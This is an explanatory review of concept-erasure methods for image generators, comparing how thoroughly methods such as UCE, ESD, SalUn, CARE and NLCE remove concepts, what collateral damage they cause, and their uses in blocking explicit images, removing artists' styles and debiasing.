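Two other tests change how the erased model generates the whole picture. In one, the researchers add extra noise at every step, which lets the model reach pictures it would normally miss. In the other, they train a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, and at each step shift the latent to raise the classifier's score. For six of the methods, the table gives the percentage of pictures in which the concept returned, as Lu and colleagues measured it, and the erased model's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

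| Method | Unfinished picture (%) | Extra noise (%) | Classifier guidance (%) | Guidance and noise (%) | Accuracy on unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.4 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |

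RECE is a closed-form method related to UCE. The task vector method reverses the direction in which training on the concept would move the weights. STEREO combines retraining with a search for prompts that still produce the concept.

UCE and ESD-x leave so much of the concept behind that they can only plausibly be described as avoiding it. Task vectors are harder to classify. Judging by the unfinished pictures alone, they seem to destroy the concept almost as thoroughly as gradient ascent, but classifier guidance brings it back in 30.2% of cases. One low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is gone, since a high score on any other sound test would be good evidence that it remains.

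Classifier guidance has a weakness as a test: the classifier itself contains information about churches, so it might produce the churches in the recovered pictures even if the model retained nothing. But the same procedure recovered only 3.7% after gradient ascent, so the classifier's information is not enough by itself, and the erased model must contribute something too.

After gradient ascent, a model might fail to finish a picture of a church simply because it is so damaged that it can hardly finish anything. Its accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 70% of UCE's (52.2/75.0). If general damage were the whole explanation, its recovery rate from unfinished pictures should also be roughly 70% of UCE's 42.7%, or 30%. The actual rate is 1.1%, so gradient ascent must have affected the target more than it affected unrelated concepts.

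High scores on one of the study's tests are only weak evidence that the erased models can still produce the concept. The researchers covered the centre of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill the gap. A classifier then recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results for all six methods, including gradient ascent. The uncovered border probably explains most of this, since the classifier may label a picture with a steeple at the top and a churchyard at the bottom as a church whatever the model puts in the middle. Filling the same gap with plain grey and classifying the result would show how much the border contributes.

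Erasure methods also differ in what the model draws in place of the concept. Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened the erasure and looked at what the model drew when given the concept's name. With gradient ascent and task vectors, Van Gogh's style degraded continuously. With both versions of ESD, the pictures changed abruptly and became diverse, as if the name had lost its connection to the style while the style remained intact.

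*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) showed that inputs found by deliberate search can also bring erased concepts back. The tests with unfinished pictures and extra noise are informative partly because they involve no such search. A powerful enough search might construct an image of a church from unrelated parts of the model, but five denoising steps or some random noise are unlikely to do that.

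### The cost to other concepts

Of the six methods, the three that leave the least of the concept in unfinished pictures also have the lowest accuracy on unrelated concepts. Accuracy on those concepts is 75.0% after UCE and 52.2% after gradient ascent. UCE may have done little damage, since Gandikota and colleagues measured 78.2% for the original model on a similar set of objects.

These results suggest a trade-off between thorough and harmless removal, but six methods are too few to show that it is unavoidable. TICoE, for example, resisted a search for prompts that produce guns and left pictures of cameras almost unchanged. That test covers only one pair of objects, though, and nobody has shown that TICoE would also pass the tests with unfinished pictures and added noise.

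UnlearnCanvas measures the damage in more detail. The table compares ESD and UCE with SalUn, which selects the weights that matter most for the target and retrains them so that the model draws another, randomly chosen concept instead. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores over all the styles and objects they erased.

| Method | Style erased: removal (%) | Other styles kept (%) | Objects kept (%) | Object erased: removal (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Styles kept (%) |
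|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

SalUn removes somewhat less than the other two but preserves far more, especially when the target is an object. The replacement it uses probably helps. SalUn's pictures contain recognisable outlines of some other object, unlike ESD's, and keep more of the requested style. Across all targets, the classifier assigned SalUn's replacements to 11 different objects.

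SalUn is also competitive with much newer methods. Its three object scores average 94.3%, while Cassano and colleagues reached 95.3% with patch embedding replacement, using G-SAE to find the object.

UCE has the worst retention in this table but the best in the study by Lu and colleagues. It also left other objects unharmed when Gandikota and colleagues tested it on Imagenette. The prompts may explain the difference. In UnlearnCanvas they all follow one template, so "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style" and "An image of cats in Van Gogh style" differ by only one word. If their token vectors overlap heavily, an edit that changes the output for one will also change it for the other. The models differ too, because Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on the benchmark's pictures. Whatever the reason, a retention score depends on the model and prompts as well as the method, so it is weak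 evidence about the method alone.

UCE's damage can also increase sharply from one erasure to the next. When Zhang and colleagues used it to erase six styles one after another, average retention fell from 81.4% after the first style to 29.4% after the second.

In a harder test, the target was a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. After its removal, the model should still draw cats in Van Gogh's style and dogs in Picasso's.

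| Method | Combination removed (%) | Same style, other objects kept (%) | Same object, other styles kept (%) | Unrelated prompts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |

ESD removed the combination by removing nearly everything that shared either half of it, though most unrelated prompts still worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt poorly defines the scope of the erasure. That seems right, because nothing in ESD's objective distinguishes "dogs in Van Gogh's style" from "dogs" alone or "Van Gogh's style" alone. UCE damaged the related prompts just as badly, and it also damaged most of the unrelated ones. SalUn did the least damage, but it left the combination in place more than half the time.

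Damage to neighbouring concepts also occurs beyond painted photographs and these three methods. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that all six methods it tested, with 20,224 pictures for each erased model, unintentionally affected concepts close in meaning to the target.

### Protecting the neighbours

Two methods from 2026 try to prevent this without retraining the model. Both identify what the target shares with its neighbours before removing anything.

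Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, call their method CARE. It modifies an earlier method, AdaVD, which changes the values in cross-attention while the model runs. AdaVD records the value vector t that the target's name produces. When a prompt produces a similar vector v, AdaVD subtracts the part of v that points along t:

$$v' = v-g\,\frac{t^Tv}{t^Tt}\,t$$

The gate g is near zero for dissimilar prompts, so they stay as they were. The trouble is that t for Bruce Lee includes whatever the model uses for faces in general, and subtracting it removes part of everyone's face. CARE therefore replaces t in the subtraction with a different direction, d:

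$$d=\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

The rows of B are the values for M concepts to keep, which Upman and colleagues call anchors. In Kumari and colleagues' method, anchors are instead replacements for the target. Multiplying by the inverse matrix shrinks the parts of t that are also strong in the concepts to keep.

For example, let the first of two dimensions hold general face structure and the second hold what is particular to Bruce Lee. His vector is (0.8, 0.6), every anchor is (1, 0), and γ is 0.2. The matrix to invert has 1.2 and 0.2 on its diagonal, which gives d = (0.67, 3), a direction that is almost entirely particular to him. With the gate fully open, the two methods have these effects:

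| Value vector | After AdaVD | After CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0.64, −0.14) |
| Another person (1, 0) | (0.36, −0.48) | (0.95, −0.21) |

CARE replaces Bruce Lee's face with a different one and barely changes the other person. A very large γ makes d point along t again, which turns CARE into AdaVD.

Upman and colleagues measured erasure by the CLIP score for the target concept, where lower is better. They measured damage by an FID for other concepts, where lower means the pictures stayed closer to the original model's.

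| Target | CLIP, original | CLIP, AdaVD | CLIP, CARE | Neighbour | FID, AdaVD | FID, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5 | 20.3 | 19.4 | Mickey Mouse | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Van Gogh | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | Picasso | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | Tom Cruise | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8 | 23.3 | 21.9 | Anne Hathaway | 6.5 | 6.9 |

CARE erases all four targets more strongly than AdaVD and protects three of the four neighbours better. The gain is large for Tom Cruise and modest for the others. AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement over older methods. When the target is Snoopy, the FID for Mickey Mouse is 38.4 after concept ablation and 118.0 after MACE, a retraining method for erasing many concepts. CARE is less reliable when erasing several targets together. With Snoopy and Mickey Mouse both among the targets, Mickey's CLIP score fell only to 22.6,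 compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

In Upman and colleagues' results, γ seems to act more like a switch than the dial between erasing and preserving that they describe. At γ = 0.10, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 30.0, almost the same as in the original model. At 0.20 it was 17.2, and raising γ further, up to 1, hardly changed it.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, NLCE, which finds the neighbours automatically. NLCE searches a large pool of names, such as Wikipedia titles, for those whose embeddings are closest to the target's. It then discards abstract and obscure names and ranks the rest by their CLIP similarity to the target.

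NLCE then works in three stages. It first multiplies the key and value matrices by

$$P=I-\beta P_F+\gamma P_N P_F$$

P_F projects onto the target's directions and P_N onto the neighbours' directions. The middle term removes the target, and the last term restores the part of what was removed that lies along the neighbours' directions. (This γ is unrelated to the one in CARE.) If the target is at (1, 0), a neighbour is at (0.8, 0.6) and both strengths are 1, plain removal turns the neighbour into (0, 0.6), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with its original vector. Adding the last term gives (0.51, 0.98) instead, with a cosine of 0.90. The target becomes (0.64, 0.48), which points in the same direction as the original neighbour, so a prompt for one breed of dog may well produce another.

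In the second stage, NLCE uses cross-attention maps to find the positions where the target still has influence, and weakens attention to the target there. In the third, it sets the model's internal values to zero wherever that influence exceeds a threshold.

Shi and colleagues tested NLCE on dog breeds and on types of flower. Two breeds or two flowers are much closer to each other than most pairs of objects in UnlearnCanvas. After they erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever with NLCE, a classifier still recognised it in 16% of the pictures that should have shown it, and recognised other breeds in 79.1% of theirs. With UCE, it recognised the retriever in only 4%, but other breeds in only 49.1%. NLCE, RECE and UCE all removed another breed, the bluetick, completely. The classifier then recognised other breeds in 75.9% of their pictures with NLCE, 73.3% with RECE and 56.7% with UCE.

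The differences are much larger when ten breeds have to go at once:

| Method | Erased breeds still recognised (%) | Other breeds recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| UCE | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| ESD-x | 24.8 | 35.6 |
| AdaVD | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| NLCE | 26.8 | 91.9 |

NLCE preserves the other breeds very well here, although more than a quarter of the pictures of erased breeds still show them. Oddly, erasing ten breeds does less harm than erasing one, probably because NLCE adds a step for long lists. It checks which of the erased concepts the prompt mentions or resembles, and applies only the edits for those. If a prompt for a beagle triggers none of the ten edits, the model runs unaltered. The 91.9% therefore reflects, at least in part, how well NLCE recognises prompts. The results for single breeds are better evidence that it can separate a breed from similar ones.

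Prompts that name two celebrities avoid this problem, because the edit has to be active while the model draws both people. After Shi and colleagues erased Elon Musk, a classifier never found Musk in these pictures but found the other person in 93.3% of them. With UCE, it found the other person in 56.7%.

### Poor identification or real overlap

When erasing one breed of dog damages a model's pictures of another, the edit may have changed more than it needed to, which would be a failure to identify the concept. Or the model may use the same parts to draw both breeds, in which case no edit could fully remove one and leave the other alone. An observer can't tell which of the two happened from the damaged pictures alone.

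Some of the damage is too indiscriminate for overlap to explain well. When ESD erases an object in UnlearnCanvas, it also spoils the style of most pictures, although a horse has little in common with a watercolour effect. Similarly, after UCE erases a single combination, the model fails on most unrelated prompts.

Comparing methods on the same model gives stronger evidence. If two methods remove a concept equally completely and one does less damage, the other's extra damage was not necessary for the removal. HiRM removes objects in UnlearnCanvas slightly more often than UCE does and damages the other objects far less, so most of UCE's damage to them was avoidable. SAEParate likewise removed combinations of a style and an object with little damage to either one, so ESD's results do not show that a model must lose cartoons and dogs in order to lose cartoon dogs.

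These comparisons count a concept as removed if it no longer appears when prompted for, so they don't distinguish avoidance from destruction. A method that only redirects the prompt can pass this test without changing the parts of the model that draw the concept, so it will spare neighbouring concepts even if they use exactly the same parts. NLCE's prompt check is an extreme example. When avoidance does little damage to a neighbouring concept, that shows the two concepts' names are separable, but not whether their visual content is.

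The methods that come closer to destroying the visual content do more damage, as we would expect if concepts really overlap. But gradient ascent also specifies a concept crudely. Pictures of churches contain sky, grass and stone, so training a model to get worse at denoising them makes it worse at denoising all of these. VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, which suggests a fairer test. Researchers could apply gradient ascent and a method of this kind to the same concept, adjust both until equally little of the concept returns when the model starts from unfinished pictures, and compare the damage. If the paired pictures reduced the damage to near zero, the cause would be poor identification of the concept. Damage that persisted however precisely the training pictures isolated the concept would suggest overlap.

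Overlap should also harm the same neighbours whichever method does the erasing. Upman and colleagues describe Melania Trump as a target highly entangled with other faces, and cite the slightly worse result for Anne Hathaway as a sign of this. The evidence is thin, because in a smaller run with the same two people, CARE protected Hathaway better than AdaVD did (FID 5.1 compared with 6.9).

In their experiments, Bruce Lee was erased less completely with anchors closely related to him (a CLIP score of 22.9) than with anchors that were distinct from him and chosen without reference to the test (17.2). They explain that close anchors cause the method to protect part of what is particular to the target. The more basic problem is that what counts as particular to Bruce Lee depends on who he is compared with. His martial arts poses would set him apart from politicians but not from other martial artists.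 Their explanation doesn't account for all the results, because the related anchors also protected Tom Cruise less well (an FID of 10.0 instead of 6.5).

Retraining could provide more direct evidence. If an erasure damaged a model's ability to draw both retrievers and labradors, a researcher could train the model briefly on pictures of labradors alone. If retrievers also came back, the two breeds would probably depend on shared parts of the model that the erasure had suppressed. If only labradors came back, the breeds would more likely depend on separate parts, although the training might also have built a new way of drawing labradors. The researcher would need to train an identical copy on something unrelated, such as teapots, because erased concepts sometimes return for reasons unrelated to overlap. In UnlearnCanvas, some erased styles returned while the model was learning to forget others.

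## What concept removal is used for

Whether a removal is good enough depends on its purpose. Someone who paints a tree out of a photograph only needs it gone from that one picture. A developer who releases a model's weights needs the model not to generate the concept, whatever users type. A researcher who tests a classifier with edited pictures needs the edits to change only the concept.

| Use | What changes | Where the labels come from | Stage |
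|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a generator | Units that draw visual faults | People who judge generated pictures | Experiments on GANs |
| Editing photographs | Objects under a brush stroke | A segmentation network | Online research demo |
| Preventing explicit images | Nudity, violence, horror | Lists of words, sometimes example images | Published code, though released products mostly use filters |
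| Removing artists' styles | One artist's style | The artist's name | Published code and edited models |
| Debiasing | The usual gender or race of a profession | Words for the attributes, and CLIP | Published code |
| Explaining classifiers | One attribute of a test picture | Attribute labels, or people who name a visible change | Audits of existing classifiers |

### Repairing a generator

Some units in a GAN draw visual faults instead of objects. To find them, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and, for each unit, looked at the ten in which it was most active. A person picked out 20 faulty units among the 512 in the fourth layer in about ten minutes. Ablating these 20 lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Human raters preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when 20 random units were ablated instead.

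These FIDs come from 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the pictures were among the generator's worst. The improvement in its ordinary output is probably smaller.

Bau and colleagues also tried an automatic alternative to the human judge. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures, took the 10,000 in which the unit was most active and computed their FID against real photographs. Of the 20 units with the worst FID, 10 were also on the list made by hand.

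This method can give a unit a bad FID simply because the unit has a narrow meaning. If a unit draws domes, nearly all of its 10,000 pictures will contain domes, so as a set they will differ from real photographs of churches even if every picture is flawless. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found a likely case in a church GAN, where one unit had the fifth-worst FID among 512 units but the pictures that activated it looked natural.

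Their own method uses human labels again. They marked 2,000 generated pictures as normal or faulty and trained a classifier on these and real photographs. Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions behind a classifier's decision, then shows roughly where the fault is. A unit's score is the average IoU between its active area and that region, so the method is GAN Dissection with "fault" as the concept.

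Tousi and colleagues first ablated the 20 highest-scoring units in one layer. In a gentler version, they went through the first six layers in order and weakened the top 20% of units in each. A unit with a score of 0.4, for example, keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 54% of its value. They compared the methods on 1,000 faulty pictures from each of three GANs:

| Pictures | FID, churches | FID, faces | FID, bedrooms |
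|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, before repair | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen with the classifier, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units chosen with the classifier, six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The labels clearly helped. Choosing units by FID made the faces worse than they were before the repair, and worse than ablating random units did. The six-layer version closed more than 90% of the gap between faulty and normal churches, but less than a quarter of the gap for faces. People who looked at 500 repaired pictures from each GAN classed about half as normal and most of the rest as improved.

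The repair sometimes removed a person's glasses or sunglasses when the fault was in the background. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned something undesirable from its training pictures. If glasses were more common in the faulty faces, for instance, the classifier may also have learned to treat them as a sign of a fault. FID would hardly reveal this mistake, because a face without glasses looks realistic.

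On StyleGAN2, the repair lowered the FID only from 117.91 to 113.08, in a test with just 100 pictures. So there is good evidence that a few units cause many of the faults in older GANs, but not that ablating units is a practical way to repair newer generators.

### Painting objects in and out of photographs

*Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) describes GANPaint, an editor that lets a user upload a photograph, choose an object such as a dome or a tree, and brush it in or out. The object's name comes from the segmentation network used to label the units, and the user chooses the location.

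The editor must first find internal values r from which the GAN redraws the photograph. A trained network makes an initial guess, and gradient descent improves it. This works almost perfectly for pictures the GAN generated, but only roughly for real photographs. The church GAN, for instance, leaves out people and vehicles, which it apparently cannot draw well.

The brush stroke then changes r at the fourth layer:

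$$r_{\text{edit}}=(1-\alpha)\odot r+\alpha\odot(s\,k)$$

Here α is 1 for the object's units at the brushed positions and 0 elsewhere, k holds each unit's average value where the object is present, and s is the strength. If a dome unit averages 6 on domes, painting at strength 1 sets it to 6. Erasing uses strength 0, which ablates the units at those positions.

The result still looks like the GAN's rough copy of the photograph. To recover the details, a small network learns to multiply the values in the later layers by factors close to 1, until the pixels outside the brush stroke match the original. The early layers stay unchanged because they determine which objects appear and where. This step takes up to 30 seconds on one processor, and the editor shows a rougher preview meanwhile.

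Bau and colleagues asked 206 people to compare this method with older ways of blending a generated object into a photograph. There were 1,200 comparisons for each alternative, all based on the same 20 edited pictures:

| Alternative | Preferred to GANPaint's method (%) |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8 |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6 |
| Poisson blending | 44.2 |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2 |
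| The GAN's picture without adaptation | 37.4 |

The advantage over the best older method is small, and with only 20 pictures, it could depend on which ones the researchers chose. The raters judged how realistic an inserted object looked, so the study did not measure how well GANPaint removes objects. When one user tried to erase all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. That fits the earlier finding that chairs remain after their units are ablated.

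GANPaint's clean results are also only weak evidence that the units represent just the chosen object, because the final step restores every pixel outside the brush stroke and so hides any side effects there. This helps someone editing a photograph, but a researcher studying selectivity would need to look at the picture before that step.

The system was limited to 256 × 256 pixel images and could not add things the GAN had not learned to generate. Bau and colleagues put it online as a demo and expected the quality to improve with better generators.

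### Preventing explicit images

Developers can try to stop a model from generating explicit images by removing such images from the training data, altering the trained model, or intervening during generation. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 took the first approach, filtering the training set with an automatic classifier. Gandikota and colleagues compared that model with Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after applying ESD-u, an erasure method, which they gave only the word "nudity". On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a detector called NudeNet flagged exposed body parts in 796 images from the original version 1.4, 417 from version 2.0, and 134 from version 1.4 after erasure.

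Filtering removed 48% of the flagged images, while erasure removed 83% with a tiny fraction of the computation. The comparison is not entirely fair to filtering, because version 2.0 also differs from 1.4 in other ways, including its text encoder. The numbers also depend on the details of the test, and in the later evaluation of UCE, ESD-u removed only 64% on the same prompts.

The most systematic comparison is *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which tested 13 methods for removing "not safe for work" (NSFW) concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four sets of prompts. To choose a detector, the researchers had three experts label each of 8,015 images from the unaltered model for nudity, violence and horror. The detector that agreed most with the experts was a model that answers questions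 about pictures, which the researchers asked whether each image showed the concept. A widely used alternative found only 16% of the images that the experts had labelled as horror.

The labels also show why blocking offensive words is not enough. About half of the prompts with low offensiveness scores led to unsafe images. The 500 prompts taken from the message board 4chan were all highly offensive, but only 23% of the resulting images were unsafe, because many of the prompts expressed opinions and described nothing visible.

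Chen and colleagues first had each method remove all three themes together, specified by 14 words such as "nudity", "blood" and "disturbing", or by images generated from them. They then removed each theme separately. They also tested the methods with hostile prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a program that searches for wordings that evoke unsafe content. Image quality was measured on 10,000 ordinary captions. The table shows six of the methods:

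| Method | All three themes removed (%) | Nudity removed, I2P prompts (%) | Nudity removed, hostile prompts (%) | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 91.8 | 97.0 | 93.9 | 33.4 |
| AU | 70.6 | 72.1 | 92.1 | 22.2 |
| SalUn | 64.0 | 80.9 | 73.7 | 24.7 |
| MACE | 33.5 | 65.1 | 91.9 | 51.2 |
| UCE | 26.1 | 64.6 | 49.5 | 33.7 |
| ESD-u | 5.4 | 64.0 | 44.3 | 17.8 |

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each denoising step away from unsafe concepts without changing the model's weights. SLD-Max is its strongest setting. AU retrains the text encoder against prompts designed to bring the concept back, which takes about ten hours.

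ESD-u removed 64% of nudity when nudity was the only target, but only 5.4% of unsafe images when all 14 words were the target. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results of retraining methods to settings that need tuning for each concept, which they deliberately did not tune. The low FID of ESD-u is less impressive given how little it removed, since a model that has hardly changed will usually draw ordinary pictures as well as before.

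Horror was the hardest theme for the retraining methods to remove. It often depends on mood and setting rather than on visible things like nudity or blood. For nudity, the choice of word also mattered. In a small test with negative prompts, steering away from "nudity" suppressed 60% of unsafe images from prompts about genitalia, but steering away from "genitalia" suppressed only 15% of those from prompts about nudity.

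To measure selectivity, Chen and colleagues compared how often each method removed exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals with how often it removed exposed feet, armpits and bellies. At its medium setting, SLD removed the first group 12 percentage points more often than the second, while SalUn removed the second group 6 points more often. Chen and colleagues explain that SalUn learns from whole images of naked people, so it associates the entire body with nudity.

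Filtering the training data was the least effective method in this study. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data was filtered less strictly than that of 2.0, produced only 2% fewer unsafe images than version 1.4 overall, and 14% more on one of the four sets of prompts.

No method in the table combines strong removal with good pictures and weights that are safe to release. SLD-Max removes the most, but anyone with the model's files can switch it off. They can also switch off the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and turns explicit images black. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 also relies on filters, according to Chen and colleagues. Its developers say they filtered the training data, and they trained separate classifiers for several kinds of unsafe content. Filters are more practical for a service like this, where users never have the weights.

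Developers now also have a legal reason to act. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the people shown. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban covers selling, deploying and using such systems in the EU, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban includes "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that it also applies to services without sufficient protection against such misuse, but not to legal nudity.

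The EU's ban on nudify apps does not require developers to erase nudity from a model. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) describes the requirement as "robust technical safeguards" and quotes a regulator in Luxembourg who says the rules concern a system's purpose and use rather than its technology. Either erasure or a filter might count as such a safeguard. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

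Concept erasure is poorly suited to this ban. Whether a picture is illegal depends on who is in it and whether that person consented, and consent is not visible in an image. Erasing nudity completely would also stop the model from generating lawful pictures. Nudification apps start from a photograph, whereas the tests by Gandikota and Chen start from text, so a good score on I2P is weak evidence of how a model would handle a photograph of a real person.

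Enforcement is a more immediate problem. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports a German think tank's count, which found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. People who run such sites have no reason to use a model with nudity erased, so better erasure would mainly help developers who already want to prevent misuse.

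### Removing an artist's style

Gandikota and colleagues tested style removal with ESD-x, a method that needs only the name of the artist or series. Their five targets were Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, and Kelly McKernan, one of the artists who sued the makers of Stable Diffusion in 2023.

No classifier could determine whether a picture was in McKernan's style, so Gandikota and colleagues had 13 people answer about 170 questions each. Each question showed five real works by one artist and a sixth picture, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth.

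| Sixth picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion, asked for the artist's style | 3.21 |
| The same, with the artist as a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| The same, with SLD | 2.00 |
| The same, after ESD-x | 1.12 |

The participants were unsure even about genuine works, which scored only 0.69 points higher than works by a similar artist. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that style is highly subjective. The unedited model's imitations scored slightly higher than the works by similar human artists, which helps explain why artists object to the imitations.

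ESD-x clearly prevents the imitation, but its pictures score 1.12 for resemblance to Kinkade's work, far below the 3.16 for a similar artist. If the method had removed only what distinguishes Kinkade from painters like him, its pictures should have scored close to 3.16, so it probably also removes a good deal that he shares with them. This fits ESD's training objective, which pushes the model away from everything Kinkade's name adds.

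Participants also rated pictures imitating artists whose styles had not been erased, and were more likely to accept these as genuine after ESD-x than after the other two methods. So ESD-x did not just ruin the model's ability to imitate artists in general. But the study covers five targets and a few participants, which is far too few to estimate how often an erased style is still recognisable.

Gandikota and colleagues have published their code and edited models, so a developer could use the method now. It is less clear what counts as a successful removal. An artist may want the model to ignore their name, or to stop producing anything that buyers could mistake for their work. The second goal depends on the judgement of viewers, who in this study could not reliably tell similar artists apart.

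### Balancing the people in pictures of professions

When asked for a CEO, Stable Diffusion drew a woman in only 6% of pictures. Debiasing removes this assumption while leaving the profession itself in place. Gandikota and colleagues do it with UCE, whose formula needs a target output for each concept on the edit list. For a profession with the embedding c, the target is

$$v^*=W_{\text{old}}\,(c+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_pa_p)$$

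where a₁ to a_p are the embeddings of attribute words, such as "male" and "female", and the numbers α control how much of each to add. The right amounts vary between professions, and changing one profession can shift others. The method therefore finds them in a loop:

1. The current model draws a set of pictures for every profession on the edit list.
2. CLIP classifies the people in them, which gives the current proportions.
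3. If a profession is within five percentage points of the desired proportions, it moves to the preserve list.
4. For the others, the method adjusts α according to the remaining gap, and UCE computes new weights.

The loop ends when the edit list is empty. Moving finished professions to the preserve list prevents later edits from undoing the earlier ones.

Gandikota and colleagues measured the result by the distance from an even split, divided by the desired share:

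$$\Delta=\frac{|p_{\text{desired}}-p_{\text{actual}}|}{p_{\text{desired}}}$$

A value of 0 means an even split and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. For CEOs, Δ is (0.50 − 0.06)/0.50 = 0.88. They generated 250 pictures for each profession, and CLIP again did the classifying:

| Profession | Original model | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
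| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Average of 35 professions | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

An average of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.22 to about 61 to 39, which is a large improvement but still well short of balance. Giving TIME a preserve list as well lowered its average from 0.44 to 0.31, so a good part of UCE's advantage comes from protecting the professions already edited. UCE reached 0.27 when the same edit also erased artists' styles and nudity, which suggests that these goals do not conflict much.

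The same classifier guides the edit and measures its success, as the segmentation network did in the search for tree units. If CLIP tends to misread women in uniform as men, for example, it will steer the edit toward the wrong proportions, and the final score will not show the error. Human labels for a sample of the pictures would help to detect it. The test also uses only two gender categories, which Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge leaves out non-binary people.

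They did not measure racial balance, because neither CLIP nor people can reliably determine race from a picture. Instead, they showed example pictures from the edited model, which depict a wider range of people.

Balancing one attribute can also unbalance another. The model drew men in 48% of pictures of "a black person" but in 96% of pictures of "a native american person", so adding more Native Americans to pictures of doctors could also add more men. Other words in the prompt also affect the share of men. The model drew a man half the time for "a person" but 88% of the time for "a successful person". An edit that balances men and women for "doctor" may therefore not balance them for "a successful doctor".

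### Testing classifiers with edited pictures

Concept removal can also help to explain a different model, one that classifies pictures. A researcher changes one concept in a picture and records how the classifier's prediction changes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect*, define the average change as

$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(c=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(c=0)]$$

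Here f(x) is the classifier's output for picture x, and "do" means that the researcher sets the concept to present (1) or absent (0). If the researcher instead compared existing pictures of faces with and without glasses, the result would mix the effects of glasses and age, because people with glasses tend to be older.

Tousi's classifier of faulty pictures would be a good candidate for this test. If it treats glasses as a fault, adding glasses to normal faces should raise its score. Suppose the average score is 0.42 with glasses and 0.30 without, which gives an effect of 0.12. This estimate is accurate only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the score. When Shen and colleagues added glasses to a face, the person also looked older. If glasses by themselves add 0.05 and looking older adds 0.07, the researcher will attribute to glasses more than twice their real effect.

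Scoring the edited faces with a separate age classifier would reveal this problem, and projection might fix it, but only because age has labels. Any blur or smear left by the editing could also raise this classifier's score, even if glasses have no effect, because it is itself a fault.

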